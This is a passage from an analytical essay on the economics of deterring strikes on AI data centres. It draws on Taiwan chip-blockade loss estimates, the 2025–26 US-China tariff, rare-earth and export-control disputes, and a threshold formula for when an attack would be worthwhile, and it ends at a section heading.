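An attack on TSMC's Taiwanese factories, or a blockade that stopped their exports, would immediately satisfy the first premise. China exports more electronics and cars than any other country, and many of them contain Taiwanese chips. Attacking the chip supply would therefore harm China's own access to it, according to the July 2026 model of AI delays.

Some chip factories, however, serve only one side. SMIC's 7-nanometre lines make almost nothing but Huawei's smartphone processors and Chinese AI chips. If the United States bombed them, American companies would lose almost nothing directly, while China would lose most of its domestic supply of AI processors. China has no equivalent target, because the factories that matter most to American AI developers are in Taiwan and also make chips for Chinese industry. Shared dependence on chip factories therefore restrains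 Beijing much more than Washington.

### Estimates of a blockade and a war

In February 2026, Bloomberg Economics published the most detailed recent estimates of the economic losses from a year-long Chinese blockade of Taiwan and from a year-long war in which the United States intervenes. The losses come from chip shortages, disrupted trade and falling financial markets.

Bloomberg's economists estimated the chip shortages from 2024 production capacity. Without Taiwan, the world would lose 62 percent of its cutting-edge logic chips and 31 percent of less advanced ones. They assumed that a manufacturer can't finish a product with a chip missing, so output falls in line with chip supply. In a blockade, production of smartphones and other advanced electronics would fall by 60 percent, and production of cars and home electronics by 30 percent. They then used tables of what each industry buys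 from the others to estimate the knock-on losses, such as lower metal output when carmakers cut back.

For trade, they assumed 50 percent tariffs between the United States and China in a blockade. In a war, they assumed that the two countries would stop trading and that damaged or closed ports would delay shipping across East Asia. Where an industry suffered from both missing chips and lost exports, they counted only the larger loss. They also modelled a jump in market volatility, which in the war case was similar to the one after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

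| Loss of GDP in the first year (percent) | Blockade | War |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 12.5 | 40 |
| China | 8.9 | 11 |
| United States | 3.2 | 6.6 |
| World | 5.3 | 9.6 |

Several economies outside the fighting would lose more than the United States in a war: South Korea 23 percent, Japan 14.7 percent and the European Union 10.9 percent. The 40 percent loss for Taiwan is an assumption based on other modern wars.

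China's loss from a blockade is almost the invented 9 percent in the earlier example. With the example's other numbers, China would need a V of about 182 to justify the blockade. If the United States bombed Chinese data centres and expected China to respond with such a blockade, it would lose 3.2 percent itself and need a V of about 87 to justify the bombing. Both thresholds should be higher, because an attempt to break the blockade could start a war, and the example assumes an expected military loss of only 2 percent.

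The estimates leave out some large losses. Bloomberg's economists did not count a Chinese ban on exports of critical minerals and magnets, which they expect would come immediately in a war. They also warn that American share prices and investment depend so heavily on optimism about AI that a crash could be worse than their model implies. If all production that depends on chips stopped, the world would lose more than 15 percent of GDP in a war. However, stockpiles would reduce the losses, and the economists assumed for simplicity that either event would last a year. They think a war might last a few months and that a blockade would end much sooner than a year.

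In June, *The EU has a US$2 trillion Taiwan problem* (Leonard, 2026) reported newer figures from the same organisation. By these estimates, a US-China war over Taiwan would shrink world GDP by more than 8 percent and Germany's economy by about 14 percent, roughly twice the percentage loss of either the American or the Chinese economy. China's estimated loss was about equal to America's, after being well above it in the February figures. An earlier Bloomberg estimate, quoted in the U.S. Institute of Peace's *Costly Conflict*, put China's loss higher still, at 16.7 percent. Part of the drop in China's estimated loss may come from the method rather than from lower exposure, because the earlier estimate used older trade data. The estimates agree that a war would cost both countries a great deal, but they vary too much to show which would lose more.

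Leonard also describes an exercise in which European officials considered what would happen if Taiwan's chip exports halved. The officials were confident that their economies would survive, but then the delegates representing Taipei and Washington told them that all the remaining chips would go to the United States, because Taiwan relies on the Americans for defence. If that is right, a partial disruption would harm Europe far more than the United States, and economic loss would restrain Washington less than one would expect from the trade figures.

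Rhodium Group's *The Global Economic Disruptions from a Taiwan Conflict*, from December 2022, estimates that a blockade would put economic activity worth well over $2 trillion a year at risk. About $1.6 trillion of this is revenue that companies would lose without Taiwanese chips, $565 billion is other trade with Taiwan, and $270 billion is Chinese trade that would suffer as banks stopped lending to finance it. Some of this activity would continue or move elsewhere, so the total is not a loss of GDP. But it excludes sanctions, military escalation and all knock-on effects, and Rhodium's analysts regard it as a minimum.

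### Short blockades and long ones

In the German Marshall Fund's *If China Attacks Taiwan* (2025), Logan Wright and Charlie Vest of Rhodium consider when economic losses would influence Chinese leaders. They think a major war would happen only if Beijing were so committed that economic consequences had become secondary. In a minor conflict, such as a few weeks of skirmishes and a partial quarantine of Taiwan's ports, China would have limited aims and weigh them against its economic interests.

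Exports are worth 20 percent of China's GDP, compared with 10 percent for the United States, and China has relied on foreign customers for growth since its property market collapsed. Wright and Vest conclude that China can't credibly threaten a long confrontation while it puts growth first, because it also has to persuade those customers that business will soon return to normal.

A brief quarantine could still cause little economic harm outside Taiwan. Companies hold enough chips for several weeks, and ships can sail around the island at little extra cost. But Taiwan reportedly stores less than two weeks' supply of natural gas, which generates 48 percent of its electricity. China could therefore put heavy pressure on the island before other economies suffered much.

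This makes a short blockade an attractive way to extract political concessions but almost useless for stopping an AI project. The processors already in American data centres would keep running. A few weeks without deliveries would delay the next data centres by a few weeks, or less if developers had chips in stock. To slow American AI by a year, China would probably have to stop Taiwan's exports for about a year, and by then it would be suffering the losses in Bloomberg's table. The second premise therefore holds for this purpose, because China would suffer large economic losses before the blockade had much effect on American computing power.

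Chinese missiles could do lasting damage to Taiwan's chip factories in one night, without a long siege. But China would then lose access to Taiwanese chips for years, because the factories are extremely difficult to rebuild. China would also be attacking people it regards as its own citizens.

### When an attack on a data centre spreads

Bloomberg's war scenario excludes strikes on either homeland, so it does not cover a war that begins with the bombing of a data centre. The estimate is still useful for thinking about escalation. It consists almost entirely of lost trade, chip shortages and financial losses, so it belongs under E in the formula, while damage to the two homelands and the risk of nuclear war stay under M.

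Suppose Chinese leaders thought there was a 10 percent chance that bombing American data centres would lead to the war that Bloomberg describes. Their expected economic loss would rise by 1.1 percent of GDP (10 percent of 11), and the V needed to justify the attack would rise by about 18. If American leaders saw the same risk in bombing Chinese data centres, their expected loss would rise by 0.66 percent of GDP and their threshold by 11. At a 50 percent chance of war, the threshold would rise by about 92 for China and 55 for the United States.

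The danger to Taiwan's chips can restrain leaders from attacking a data centre thousands of kilometres away, but only to the extent that they think the attack would escalate. Leaders who expect a quick raid to stay limited, as Mearsheimer suggests many do, will give that danger little weight.

CSIS's *Scared Strait* concludes that financial markets would react far more strongly to a conflict than to sanctions, and that China would suffer severe losses whether or not the major economies acted together. Chinese leaders therefore could not avoid those losses by dividing the countries that might impose sanctions.

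### The silicon shield

The silicon shield combines two ideas: China would not want to destroy a supply of chips it uses, and the United States would fight to keep that supply. McKinney (2024), in *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence*, recalls an old comparison between Taiwan's chips and Kuwait's oil. Kuwait's experience supports only the second idea. The oil did not stop Iraq from invading and was one of its reasons for doing so, but it was also part of why an American-led coalition liberated Kuwait in 1991.

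Pham and Scholten's amendment deals with this weakness. If the deterrent is the network behind TSMC, an invader can't capture it as Iraq captured the oil wells. McKinney and a colleague, Peter Harris, made a more drastic proposal in 2021, that Taiwan should threaten to destroy its own chipmaking machinery if China invaded.

Americans have considered destroying the factories too. Fortune's *Why chips have become the world's most contested resource* (2026) reports that a US Army journal published a proposal to bomb TSMC's factories if China invaded, and that the US government has considered evacuating the company's engineers. The magazine compares the proposal with Operation Catapult, in which Britain attacked the French fleet in 1940 to keep it out of German hands. The proposal suggests that some officers would give up the world's most important chip factories to deny them to a rival, though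 a journal article is not a war plan. The United States would probably lose the supply anyway after a successful invasion, so bombing the factories would be a smaller sacrifice than it sounds.

The more serious objection to the silicon shield is that China's aim is political. Hsiao argues that China's interest in Taiwan does not depend on any economic benefit. She points out that Beijing treated unification as essential long before advanced language models existed, and that Xi Jinping has tied his personal legacy to it. She also cites a proposal before Chinese regulators to stop companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from using foreign factories, including TSMC's, for their advanced chips. China would be unlikely to consider this if it wanted Taiwan mainly for its chip industry.

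If Hsiao is right, the earlier formula understates China's willingness to act against Taiwan, because it counts only the danger that an attack removes. If Chinese leaders also valued the political gain from a blockade at 5 percent of a year's GDP, and the economic loss were 8.9 percent, as Bloomberg estimates, the V needed to justify the blockade would fall from about 182 to about 98. A blockade that both brought unification closer and slowed American AI might therefore be worthwhile even if neither motive could justify it alone.

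China's desire to govern Taiwan can also restrain it, because a ruined island with a hostile population would be a poor prize. Bloomberg Economics says a failed invasion would be catastrophic for the Communist Party, which has staked its legitimacy on unification. Chinese leaders might well refuse to risk that outcome over an American data centre, however much they feared the AI being trained there.

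### Why AI has raised the stakes more for Washington

Hsiao argues that competition over AI has made Taiwan more important to the United States than to China. American AI companies need a growing number of Taiwan's chips, and OpenAI has turned to TSMC to manufacture its first in-house AI chip. Chinese AI companies have had to plan to do without Taiwanese factories. According to Brookings (2026), Taiwan exported more by value to the United States than China did in December 2025, for the first time in many years, mostly because of demand for semiconductors.

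This makes Taiwan's factories now a better target for a Chinese government that wanted to slow American AI, because stopping their exports would hurt the leading American developers more and Chinese ones less. The rest of China's economy would still suffer. Huawei has a largely independent supply chain, but Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo and Honor buy processors that TSMC makes for Qualcomm and MediaTek. Most of the 8.9 percent that China would lose comes from industries like phone-making, so barring AI companies from foreign factories would reduce that loss only slightly.

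The same change gives Washington more reason to avoid any conflict that might spread to Taiwan, including one it started by bombing Chinese data centres. It may also make American leaders more willing to fight if China acts first. *Taiwan Is the Key to AI Dominance* (2026), a Wall Street Journal opinion article published in May, argues that the United States can't let its chief rival control the industrial base on which the AI race depends. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, holds that a war between great powers would be far worse for Americans than losing the chips. Chinese leaders can't be sure which view would prevail. As long as the first view has influential supporters, attacking Taiwan to slow American AI carries a high risk of war with the United States.

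### How fast dependence is falling

American dependence on Taiwan for chips has barely fallen. Brookings judges that years of subsidies and diplomatic pressure have changed it "only at the margins", while demand for AI chips has increased it. TSMC began commercial production in Arizona in late 2024 and has promised several more factories there. President Trump expects the United States to have half of the chip manufacturing business by the end of his term in 2029. Hsiao doubts that the American factories will make a meaningful difference before the AI competition reaches a decisive stage, because shortages of workers and water limit how quickly they can expand. In October 2025, Nvidia and TSMC presented the first wafer of Blackwell AI processors made in Arizona, but the chips still had to go to Taiwan for packaging.

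Carmakers may become less exposed to a loss of Taiwan's chips. Bloomberg's analysts estimate that such a loss would put up to 1.9 million vehicles from BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen at risk in 2026. They expect that number to fall to about 1 million in 2030 as new chip factories open in the United States and Europe.

China's progress in chipmaking varies by product. Goujon and colleagues estimate that SMIC and Huawei could make about 1.2 million of Huawei's Ascend AI processors in 2027 if they used a quarter of their 7-nanometre capacity and yields (the share of chips that work) were very poor. With half the capacity and a 50 percent yield, they could make more than 6 million. Nvidia shipped 6 million of its Blackwell processors in the year to the third quarter of 2025, and each has much more computing power than an Ascend. Huawei's flagship system needs 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's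 to provide the same computing power.

Memory may hold China back further. The United States has banned sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China, and once Chinese stockpiles run out, the number of AI chips China can finish will depend on its domestic HBM supply. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) aimed to start mass production of an older generation, HBM3, in 2026, but has yet to show that it can deliver at scale. Its share of the world's ordinary memory capacity has grown quickly, from 10 percent in 2024 to more than 16 percent. Sales by China's five largest makers of chipmaking tools also rose, at an annual rate of 36 percent in the seven quarters after mid-2024, while sales in China by the five leading foreign toolmakers fell by 3 percent a year.

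Taiwan is also becoming less dependent on China. *Chapter 11 Taiwan* (2025), by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, finds that strong demand for chips and new trade partners have weakened Beijing's economic pressure on the island. This protects Taiwan from boycotts and tariffs, but it could also leave Beijing with fewer ways to press its claim to Taiwan short of military action.

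### Why uneven decoupling is dangerous

Natalucci and Rebucci compare the relationship between the United States and China to mutual assured destruction, with economic disruption in place of nuclear war. The United States can withhold chip technology and China can withhold rare earths, but each holds back because the other can do similar damage. They warn that this balance could break down if the United States no longer needed China's rare earths or if China could make chips as good as the West's. The country that ended its dependence first would have less to lose from a conflict while its rival was still dependent, so its threats would become more believable and its rival's less so.

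China already makes a large share of older chips and is gaining in ordinary memory, but it remains furthest behind in AI processors. It may therefore be able to protect most of its economy from the loss of Taiwan's chips while its AI developers are still well behind the Americans. A blockade of Taiwan would then hurt China much less, and China would still have as much reason to fear American AI.

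Suppose domestic production halved China's loss from a year-long blockade, to about 4.5 percent of GDP. If the example's other numbers stayed the same, the V needed to justify the blockade would fall from about 182 to 108. If Chinese companies then caught up in AI processors too, and the chance of subordination fell from 20 to 10 percent, the threshold would rise to about 217. Full independence in chips might thus leave China less inclined to attack than it is today, but China would first have to pass through a stage in which it was more inclined to attack.

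The United States could reach a similar position if it had enough factories and packaging plants at home to do without Taiwan and enough magnets to do without China. It would then have little economic reason not to attack Chinese data centres, and less reason to protect Taiwan from China's response. It is unclear which country will get there first. Natalucci and Rebucci's estimate of five to ten years for Chinese chip technology overlaps with their estimate for rare earth processing outside China, which is at least five years even with optimistic levels of investment.

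## What the trade disputes of 2025 showed

Natalucci and Rebucci expect the United States and China to refrain from cutting each other off because each can do similar damage in return. In 2025 each did withhold goods the other needed, though both backed down within months. The dispute is an imperfect guide to a conflict over AI because it involved no violence and began over trade deficits and fentanyl. But it soon spread to chips, chip-design software and rare earths, and it is the best recent evidence of how much economic loss the two governments will accept.

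### From the April tariffs to the summer talks

On April 2, 2025, President Trump ordered an additional 34 percent tariff on Chinese goods, as part of a package of tariffs on most of the world. China announced the same rate on American goods two days later. Each government then raised its rate until both reached 125 percent. The United States was also charging 20 percent over China's role in the fentanyl trade, as the law firm Fredrikson notes. Few exporters can sell at a profit under such tariffs.

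China also took a more targeted measure on April 4, when it began to require export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Officials approved few applications, and foreign manufacturers ran short of magnets within weeks. Ford closed its Chicago plant for a week in May because of the shortage.

By then the two governments had met in Geneva. Under the White House's *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Geneva* (2025), issued on May 12, each agreed to keep 10 percentage points of its original April tariff, suspend the other 24 for 90 days and cancel the later increases. These changes, due by May 14, would lower each country's rate by 115 points. China also agreed to suspend or remove the non-tariff measures it had taken against the United States since April 2.

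Washington thought the trade truce reached in Geneva in May 2025 covered rare earths, and when magnets stayed scarce it accused China of breaking the agreement. In late May it told the leading suppliers of chip-design software to stop selling to China without a licence. Negotiators met again in London on June 9 and 10, where China promised faster approvals and the United States promised to withdraw its newest restrictions. The United States lifted the software limits in early July. According to the White House's *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Stockholm* (2025), the two governments extended the tariff reductions after talks in Stockholm at the end of July.

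The government's treatment of the H20, an Nvidia chip, followed a similar course. Nvidia had designed the chip to comply with earlier American limits on sales to China, but the Commerce Department blocked it in April, then agreed in July to let sales resume. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) attributes the reversal to personal lobbying by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who argued that the United States gains more if China depends on American chips than if it goes without them. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that the government had included the chips in its bargain over magnets. Both accounts may be true, in which case lobbying by a company that was losing sales and pressure from China both contributed to the reversal.

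Lutnick also said on television that he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology. As Phenomenal World recounts, Chinese officials were so angry that they told developers not to buy the H20, whose supply the United States had only just restored, and a few weeks later the internet regulator banned purchases of all Nvidia chips.

### The October escalation and the Busan truce

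At the end of September the United States widened its export restrictions. It already kept a list of foreign companies that American firms could not supply without a licence. The new affiliates rule extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed firms, which added thousands of subsidiaries.

On October 9 China greatly broadened its rare earth controls, which had previously covered exports from China. The new notice, translated in CSET's *MOFCOM Notice 2025 61* (2025), added certain goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths or processing technology. A magnet made in Japan and sold to Germany could need China's permission if controlled Chinese material made up as little as 0.1 percent of its value, a threshold that the law firm Pillsbury sets out in *China Suspends Export Controls*. China would in principle refuse any export to a foreign military. The law firm Mayer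 Brown (2025) notes that the commerce ministry also planned to examine more closely exports intended for advanced chips and for AI with potential military uses.

The notice looked like retaliation because it came so soon after the affiliates rule, but it was so detailed that Chinese officials had probably started drafting it before the rule came out. Trump responded the next day by threatening a further 100 percent tariff from November 1, and share prices fell sharply.

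The tariff never took effect. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on October 30 and agreed on a truce. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists the terms. China suspended the October controls, including those on foreign-made goods, which were not due to start until December 1. It also promised general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, and agreed to buy at least 25 million tonnes of American soybeans a year until 2028. The United States suspended the affiliates rule for a year and halved the fentanyl tariff to 10 percent.

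The White House said the general licences effectively removed every such control that China had imposed since 2023. That was optimistic, because China kept its April licensing system and could use it to slow deliveries again.

### Nexperia

Another dispute that autumn involved Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. Nexperia makes simple chips, many costing only a few cents, that switch and regulate current in cars. It makes most of its wafers in Europe but sends about 70 percent of the chips to China for packaging.

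On September 30 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, saying it feared the company's owner, Wingtech, would move technology and production out of Europe. Wingtech was already on the American list, so the new affiliates rule applied to Nexperia too. China responded on October 4 by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants. Carmakers had small stocks of Nexperia's parts and could not quickly approve another supplier's. By the end of the month Honda had halted a plant in Mexico and cut output in the United States and Canada. China agreed to let shipments resume as part of the Busan deal, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November.

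A component's price is therefore a poor guide to how much damage a shortage can do. Bloomberg's economists assumed that a manufacturer can't finish a product with one chip missing, and Nexperia's customers found this to be roughly true for cars. The Dutch government had intervened at Nexperia to protect Europe's chip supply and instead interrupted it, apparently without foreseeing how much its own industry relied on the Chinese plants.

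### Weaponised interdependence

In 2019, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman introduced the term "weaponised interdependence" for using control over a chokepoint to coerce others who depend on it. They argue that global networks of finance, data and production tend to concentrate in a few hubs because companies find it cheapest to use the hub that everyone else uses. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it or cut off an opponent. The United States did both through the international banking system, tracing payments to terrorists and shutting out Iranian banks.

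A government that controls a critical point in a trade network can use it to put pressure on a rival, and may lose very little by doing so. China's rare earth exports were worth a tiny fraction of its trade with the United States, but in 2025 they gave it far more leverage than its much larger sales of clothes and furniture. The liberal view of interdependence, by contrast, treats broken trade as a loss that both sides want to avoid.

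A government also needs laws and officials to turn a market position into control over particular buyers. Washington built these up over decades, including rules that let it restrict foreign-made chips made with American tools. Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025) describes the October notice as China's first use of its own versions of those rules on foreign-made rare earth goods, together with a 50 percent ownership test like the American one. China had controlled the minerals for years but had not previously claimed a say over who could use them outside its borders.

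Farrell and Newman conclude in a later Foreign Affairs article that the United States reacted by scaling back its own threats so that its adversaries would not cripple vital parts of its economy. They point to a June 2025 speech in which Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the administration had come to realise that American industry depended deeply on potential adversaries, including China. Farrell quotes from the article in *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, a post on his newsletter, Programmable Mutter.

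If they are right, this is the balance that Natalucci and Rebucci describe. However, it covers only measures that each side can answer in kind. China can use it to discourage American chip restrictions, but it is less clear that it would discourage an American attack, because a government that has decided to bomb Chinese data centres must already expect to lose access to the minerals.

### The truce in 2026

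Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on November 19. A fourth meeting is likely in December at the G20 summit in Miami. According to the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), they agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for stable relations, and Xi called for cooperation to keep AI under human control.

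The main suspensions from Busan were due to end on November 10, but both governments renewed them, though only until January 10, 2027. AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026) lists what China extended, including the pause on its 24-point tariff, the waivers for critical minerals and the suspension of measures against 27 American companies. On the American side, *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026) lists 178 exemptions from older tariffs, the suspension of port fees on Chinese ships and the continued pause on the affiliates rule. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said in September that a short extension would leave more time to negotiate. The two governments have proposed about $60 billion of mutual tariff cuts but have not settled the details.

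American courts ruled that Trump's emergency-powers tariffs were invalid. The rulings might have been a clean test of Copeland's theory, but the administration has repeatedly said it will replace the tariffs under another law.

China has carried out only part of its side of the deal. According to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), it is on course to buy the soybeans it promised for 2026 but has bought only a fraction of the other farm goods, and its rare earth shipments are still far below their level before the 2025 escalation. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, says Beijing has learned to fulfil its promises step by step so that it has something to withhold if Washington becomes tougher.

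Washington did become tougher that month. On November 19, the day of the Shenzhen meeting, its rule on Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries took effect. Existing controls restricted shipments of advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could still rent computing power from data centres abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre that the exporter knows will provide Chinese companies with a large amount of computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of a standard measure of processing performance, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 processors, a small fraction of the number that frontier developers train on.

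Data centres already providing this service have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk of diversion, though American companies are exempt. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). (American regulations now use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so the title refers to ordinary AI chips.) Bessent's Treasury therefore helped tighten the chip controls while he was negotiating the trade truce.

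On November 23 the United States also restricted technology shipments to seven Southeast Asian companies over suspected diversion of chips to China, as International Business Times' *US Blacklists Nvidia-Linked Firm Over China Chip Fears* (2026) reports. China had threatened to retaliate against such measures, but the next day it extended the suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, this time until January 27.

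### How far the retreats support economic restraint

Most of the new restrictions of 2025 lasted only a few weeks.

| Measure | Began | Withdrawn or suspended | Time in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tariffs of 125 percent on both sides | April 2025 | May 2025 | About 5 weeks |
| American block on the H20 | April 2025 | July 2025 | About 3 months |
| American limits on chip-design software | May 2025 | July 2025 | About 5 weeks |
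| American affiliates rule | September 2025 | November 2025 | About 6 weeks |
| China's wider rare earth controls | October 2025 | November 2025 | About 4 weeks |

The retreats by Trump and Xi in 2025 are good evidence for the third premise of the economic objection, that the loss affects the leaders who decide. Domestic critics constrain both men unusually little, yet both gave up measures they had announced forcefully. The retreats are also some evidence that the losses were large, although moderate losses might have been enough because the two governments had little to gain by continuing.

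The fourth premise, that the loss exceeds the harm averted, is harder to judge from these events. The United States imposed the tariffs to reduce its trade deficit and the flow of fentanyl. A government that won't accept a magnet shortage for those goals might still accept one to avoid domination by a rival with superintelligence. The restrictions on AI technology are a better test, because some American officials believed the country's future depended on them.

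The strongest evidence comes from June 2026. An American interagency panel had approved adding more than 100 Chinese companies to the export blacklist, including the AI developer DeepSeek and the memory maker CXMT. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reports that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. The government had not updated the list since October, its longest pause in more than a decade, according to Zawya's *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms*. Concern about relations with China thus delayed a measure that security officials wanted and that directly concerned AI.

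Realists can point out that both governments kept the restrictions closest to military power and traded away those that mainly hurt ordinary industry. The United States relaxed its chip controls slightly but did not abandon them. When China suspended its ban on gallium and germanium exports, it kept a separate ban on selling dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to the American military (Global Times, *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026). This pattern is roughly what one would expect if leaders put security ahead of wealth but don't regard every dispute as a matter of security.

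Both governments also imposed many of these measures knowing how the other would respond. China widened its rare earth controls in October 2025 after seeing how the United States had reacted in the spring, and Washington introduced the rule on foreign data centres while China could still restrict minerals. Beijing renewed its waiver within a week of that rule, which suggests that it valued the truce more than immediate retaliation. It may also be saving its response for the negotiations in January.

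The United States and China have both used the truce to reduce their dependence on each other. The US Defense Department took a large stake in the Mountain Pass rare earth mine in California and signed a ten-year agreement to buy its output. China has pushed its AI developers to use domestic chips. A government that expected the truce to last would have less reason to pay for such measures. Each two-month extension gives companies and officials only a little more confidence in future trade, so on Copeland's theory the restraint is weak.

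### Tariffs can be withdrawn and strikes cannot

In most of these episodes, economic loss did not prevent the harmful act. The governments imposed the measure, saw the damage and then withdrew it. Rubio's speech suggests that senior American officials understood how much the country depended on Chinese rare earths only after the tariffs had led China to restrict them. The Dutch government learned about Nexperia's supply chain in much the same way.

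A government that learns how much harm a tariff does only after imposing it can reverse the tariff in two days, but it cannot undo an attack on a data centre. Rebuilding takes years, and people may have died. The victim's leaders would face a kind of public anger that a magnet shortage does not cause, and might keep trade closed long after both economies would have gained from reopening it. If leaders underestimate their losses before a strike, as they did before the April tariffs, they will see the economic reason for restraint only after they have attacked.

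A more hopeful conclusion is also possible. Because a strike is irreversible, leaders would presumably study its consequences more carefully than Trump studied those of a tariff he could cancel. They have also since learned to anticipate retaliation, as deterrence requires. In June 2026 the American government held off blacklisting DeepSeek even though China had not first imposed a new round of restrictions. But this was a delay in adding names to a list, and a government that believed a rival was months from superintelligence would be under far greater pressure.

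The dispute is better evidence of what might follow a strike. It showed that China can cut off magnets and cheap chips quickly enough to stop foreign factories within weeks, and that it has laws it can use to try to restrict buyers in third countries. An American president considering bombing Chinese data centres could no longer treat such retaliation as hypothetical. E, the economic loss in the formula for the attacker's choice, should therefore be higher for the United States than ordinary trade models imply, at least until the country has other suppliers.

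### Cut-offs as a substitute for strikes

Interdependence might also prevent strikes by making them unnecessary. A state that can slow its rival's AI by withholding chips or minerals has less reason to bomb the data centres that use them. The November 2026 rule has almost the same purpose as a strike under the MAIM proposal. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the rule is meant to make it harder for companies from countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips. If China had its own supply of equally good chips, the United States would not have this option, and a government determined to slow Chinese AI would have to consider sabotage or force.

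A cut-off would fit the shift towards economic coercion described in *Bilateral Conflict Risk and Trade*. It also kills nobody, and a government can tighten or relax it in small steps or offer to end it in return for inspections or slower development.

Withholding chips from a rival can make a later strike either less or more attractive. In the original example, an open strike is worthwhile only if V, the loss the attacker expects from subordination, exceeds about 183 percent of a year's GDP. Suppose the attacker first withholds chips, which lowers the chance of subordination from 20 to 16 percent. The threshold then rises to about 229 percent, because a strike would remove 30 percent of a smaller danger. But withholding chips also has two side effects that lower the threshold. The rival may retaliate by ending some trade, which leaves the attacker with less trade to lose if it later strikes.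 And a country that can't buy chips abroad will take longer to replace the ones it loses in a strike, so the strike removes more of the danger.

| Situation when the attacker considers a strike | V needed |
|---|---|
| No cut-off | 183 |
| Cut-off has lowered the chance of subordination to 16 percent | 229 |
| Cut-off, and retaliation has already cost 3 of the 9 points of trade losses | 167 |
| Cut-off, and a strike now removes 40 percent of the remaining danger instead of 30 | 172 |
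| Cut-off with both side effects | 125 |

A cut-off can make a later strike either less or more attractive. In this example, it discourages a strike only if retaliation has destroyed less than about 2.2 of the 9 points and the rival can rebuild as easily as before. American chip controls have met the first condition fairly well so far, since China has kept renewing the truce. They probably don't meet the second, because in the July 2026 model of AI delays, a country recovers from an attack mainly by adding new computing capacity, which the controls make difficult for China.

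The two countries' options are also unequal, because the United States can withhold the processors themselves, while China can withhold magnets, gallium and other materials. China's October 2025 notice also gave it a legal basis for refusing rare earths to advanced chipmakers. But stockpiles would delay the effect of a Chinese cutoff, and the shortage would hurt every customer of TSMC and ASML, including the American developers. A Chinese government that feared American superintelligence might therefore have no economic measure that would work in time, so the option of using such measures instead of an attack protects Chinese data centres more than American ones.

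### Whether cut-offs work in time

American chip controls are also slow to take effect, because a ban on new chips does not stop the ones already running. More than two years after the controls of October 2022, DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the leading American ones. DeepSeek said it had trained the model underlying R1 on H800s, a slightly weakened chip that Nvidia could legally sell to China until late 2023. Phenomenal World omits this explanation, arguing that DeepSeek either succeeded without the restricted chips, which would make the ban pointless, or obtained them illegally, which would make it ineffective. DeepSeek's account is likelier than either. If it is right, R1 is evidence that controls with gaps take years to have an effect, which makes them hard to use in an emergency.

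Rented computing power is different, because the chips are in a third country and their owner can end a Chinese customer's access immediately. The new American rule allows 90 days, but a government in a crisis could order a shorter deadline. Ending access is the closest economic equivalent to disabling a data centre, and the cheapest. It works only on developers that still rent abroad, and after November 2026 any prudent Chinese company will try to rely less on foreign rentals.

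Withholding supplies is thus most useful when a government sees a danger several years ahead. At that stage its evidence is usually weak and a strike would be hardest to justify, so a milder measure is valuable. If the rival is already automating its AI research and may be months from superintelligence, withholding next year's chips would make little difference. A government that had relied on export controls until then would have to choose between accepting the outcome and attacking.

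Using a chokepoint also weakens it, because the target develops substitutes and the threat then stops working. Pham and Scholten argue that export controls push China towards substitutes, and the same applies to China's own restrictions, which led the Pentagon to invest in a mine. The United States can't use the same chips both to slow China and to reward it for restraint, because it can't threaten to withhold chips that China no longer receives.

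Farrell thinks American officials accepted this because of what they believed about AI. He cites Graham Webster's interviews in Wired with former Biden officials, who said AI seemed close to a threshold that could bring major military and economic advantages. Farrell infers that the decisive idea was self-improving AI. If the United States would soon have a system that kept making itself better, losing its hold over China's chip supply later would hardly matter. But if such a system was a long way off, Washington was giving up a lasting advantage for a temporary delay.

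In August 2025, Farrell thought the bet was going badly. He noted that even Eric Schmidt, who had co-written the MAIM proposal that March, was now calling the timing of AGI uncertain and urging the country to stop fixating on it. AI has advanced so quickly since then that the officials' view now looks more reasonable. But faster progress also shortens the time in which a cut-off can work, which strengthens the case for using it early and completely. A government that did so would have already used its main alternative to force by the time the most dangerous period began.

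## How market losses reach the leaders who would order a strike

When a government has used up its milder measures, a few leaders must decide whether to attack, and they bear almost none of the economic loss themselves. The third premise of the economic objection is that the loss affects their decision anyway. Lost trade reaches them slowly. In 2025, for example, magnet shortages took weeks to close factories. Share and bond prices can move within minutes of a threat, so financial markets may be the quickest way for leaders to feel the economic damage from a strike.

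### How falling prices become political pressure

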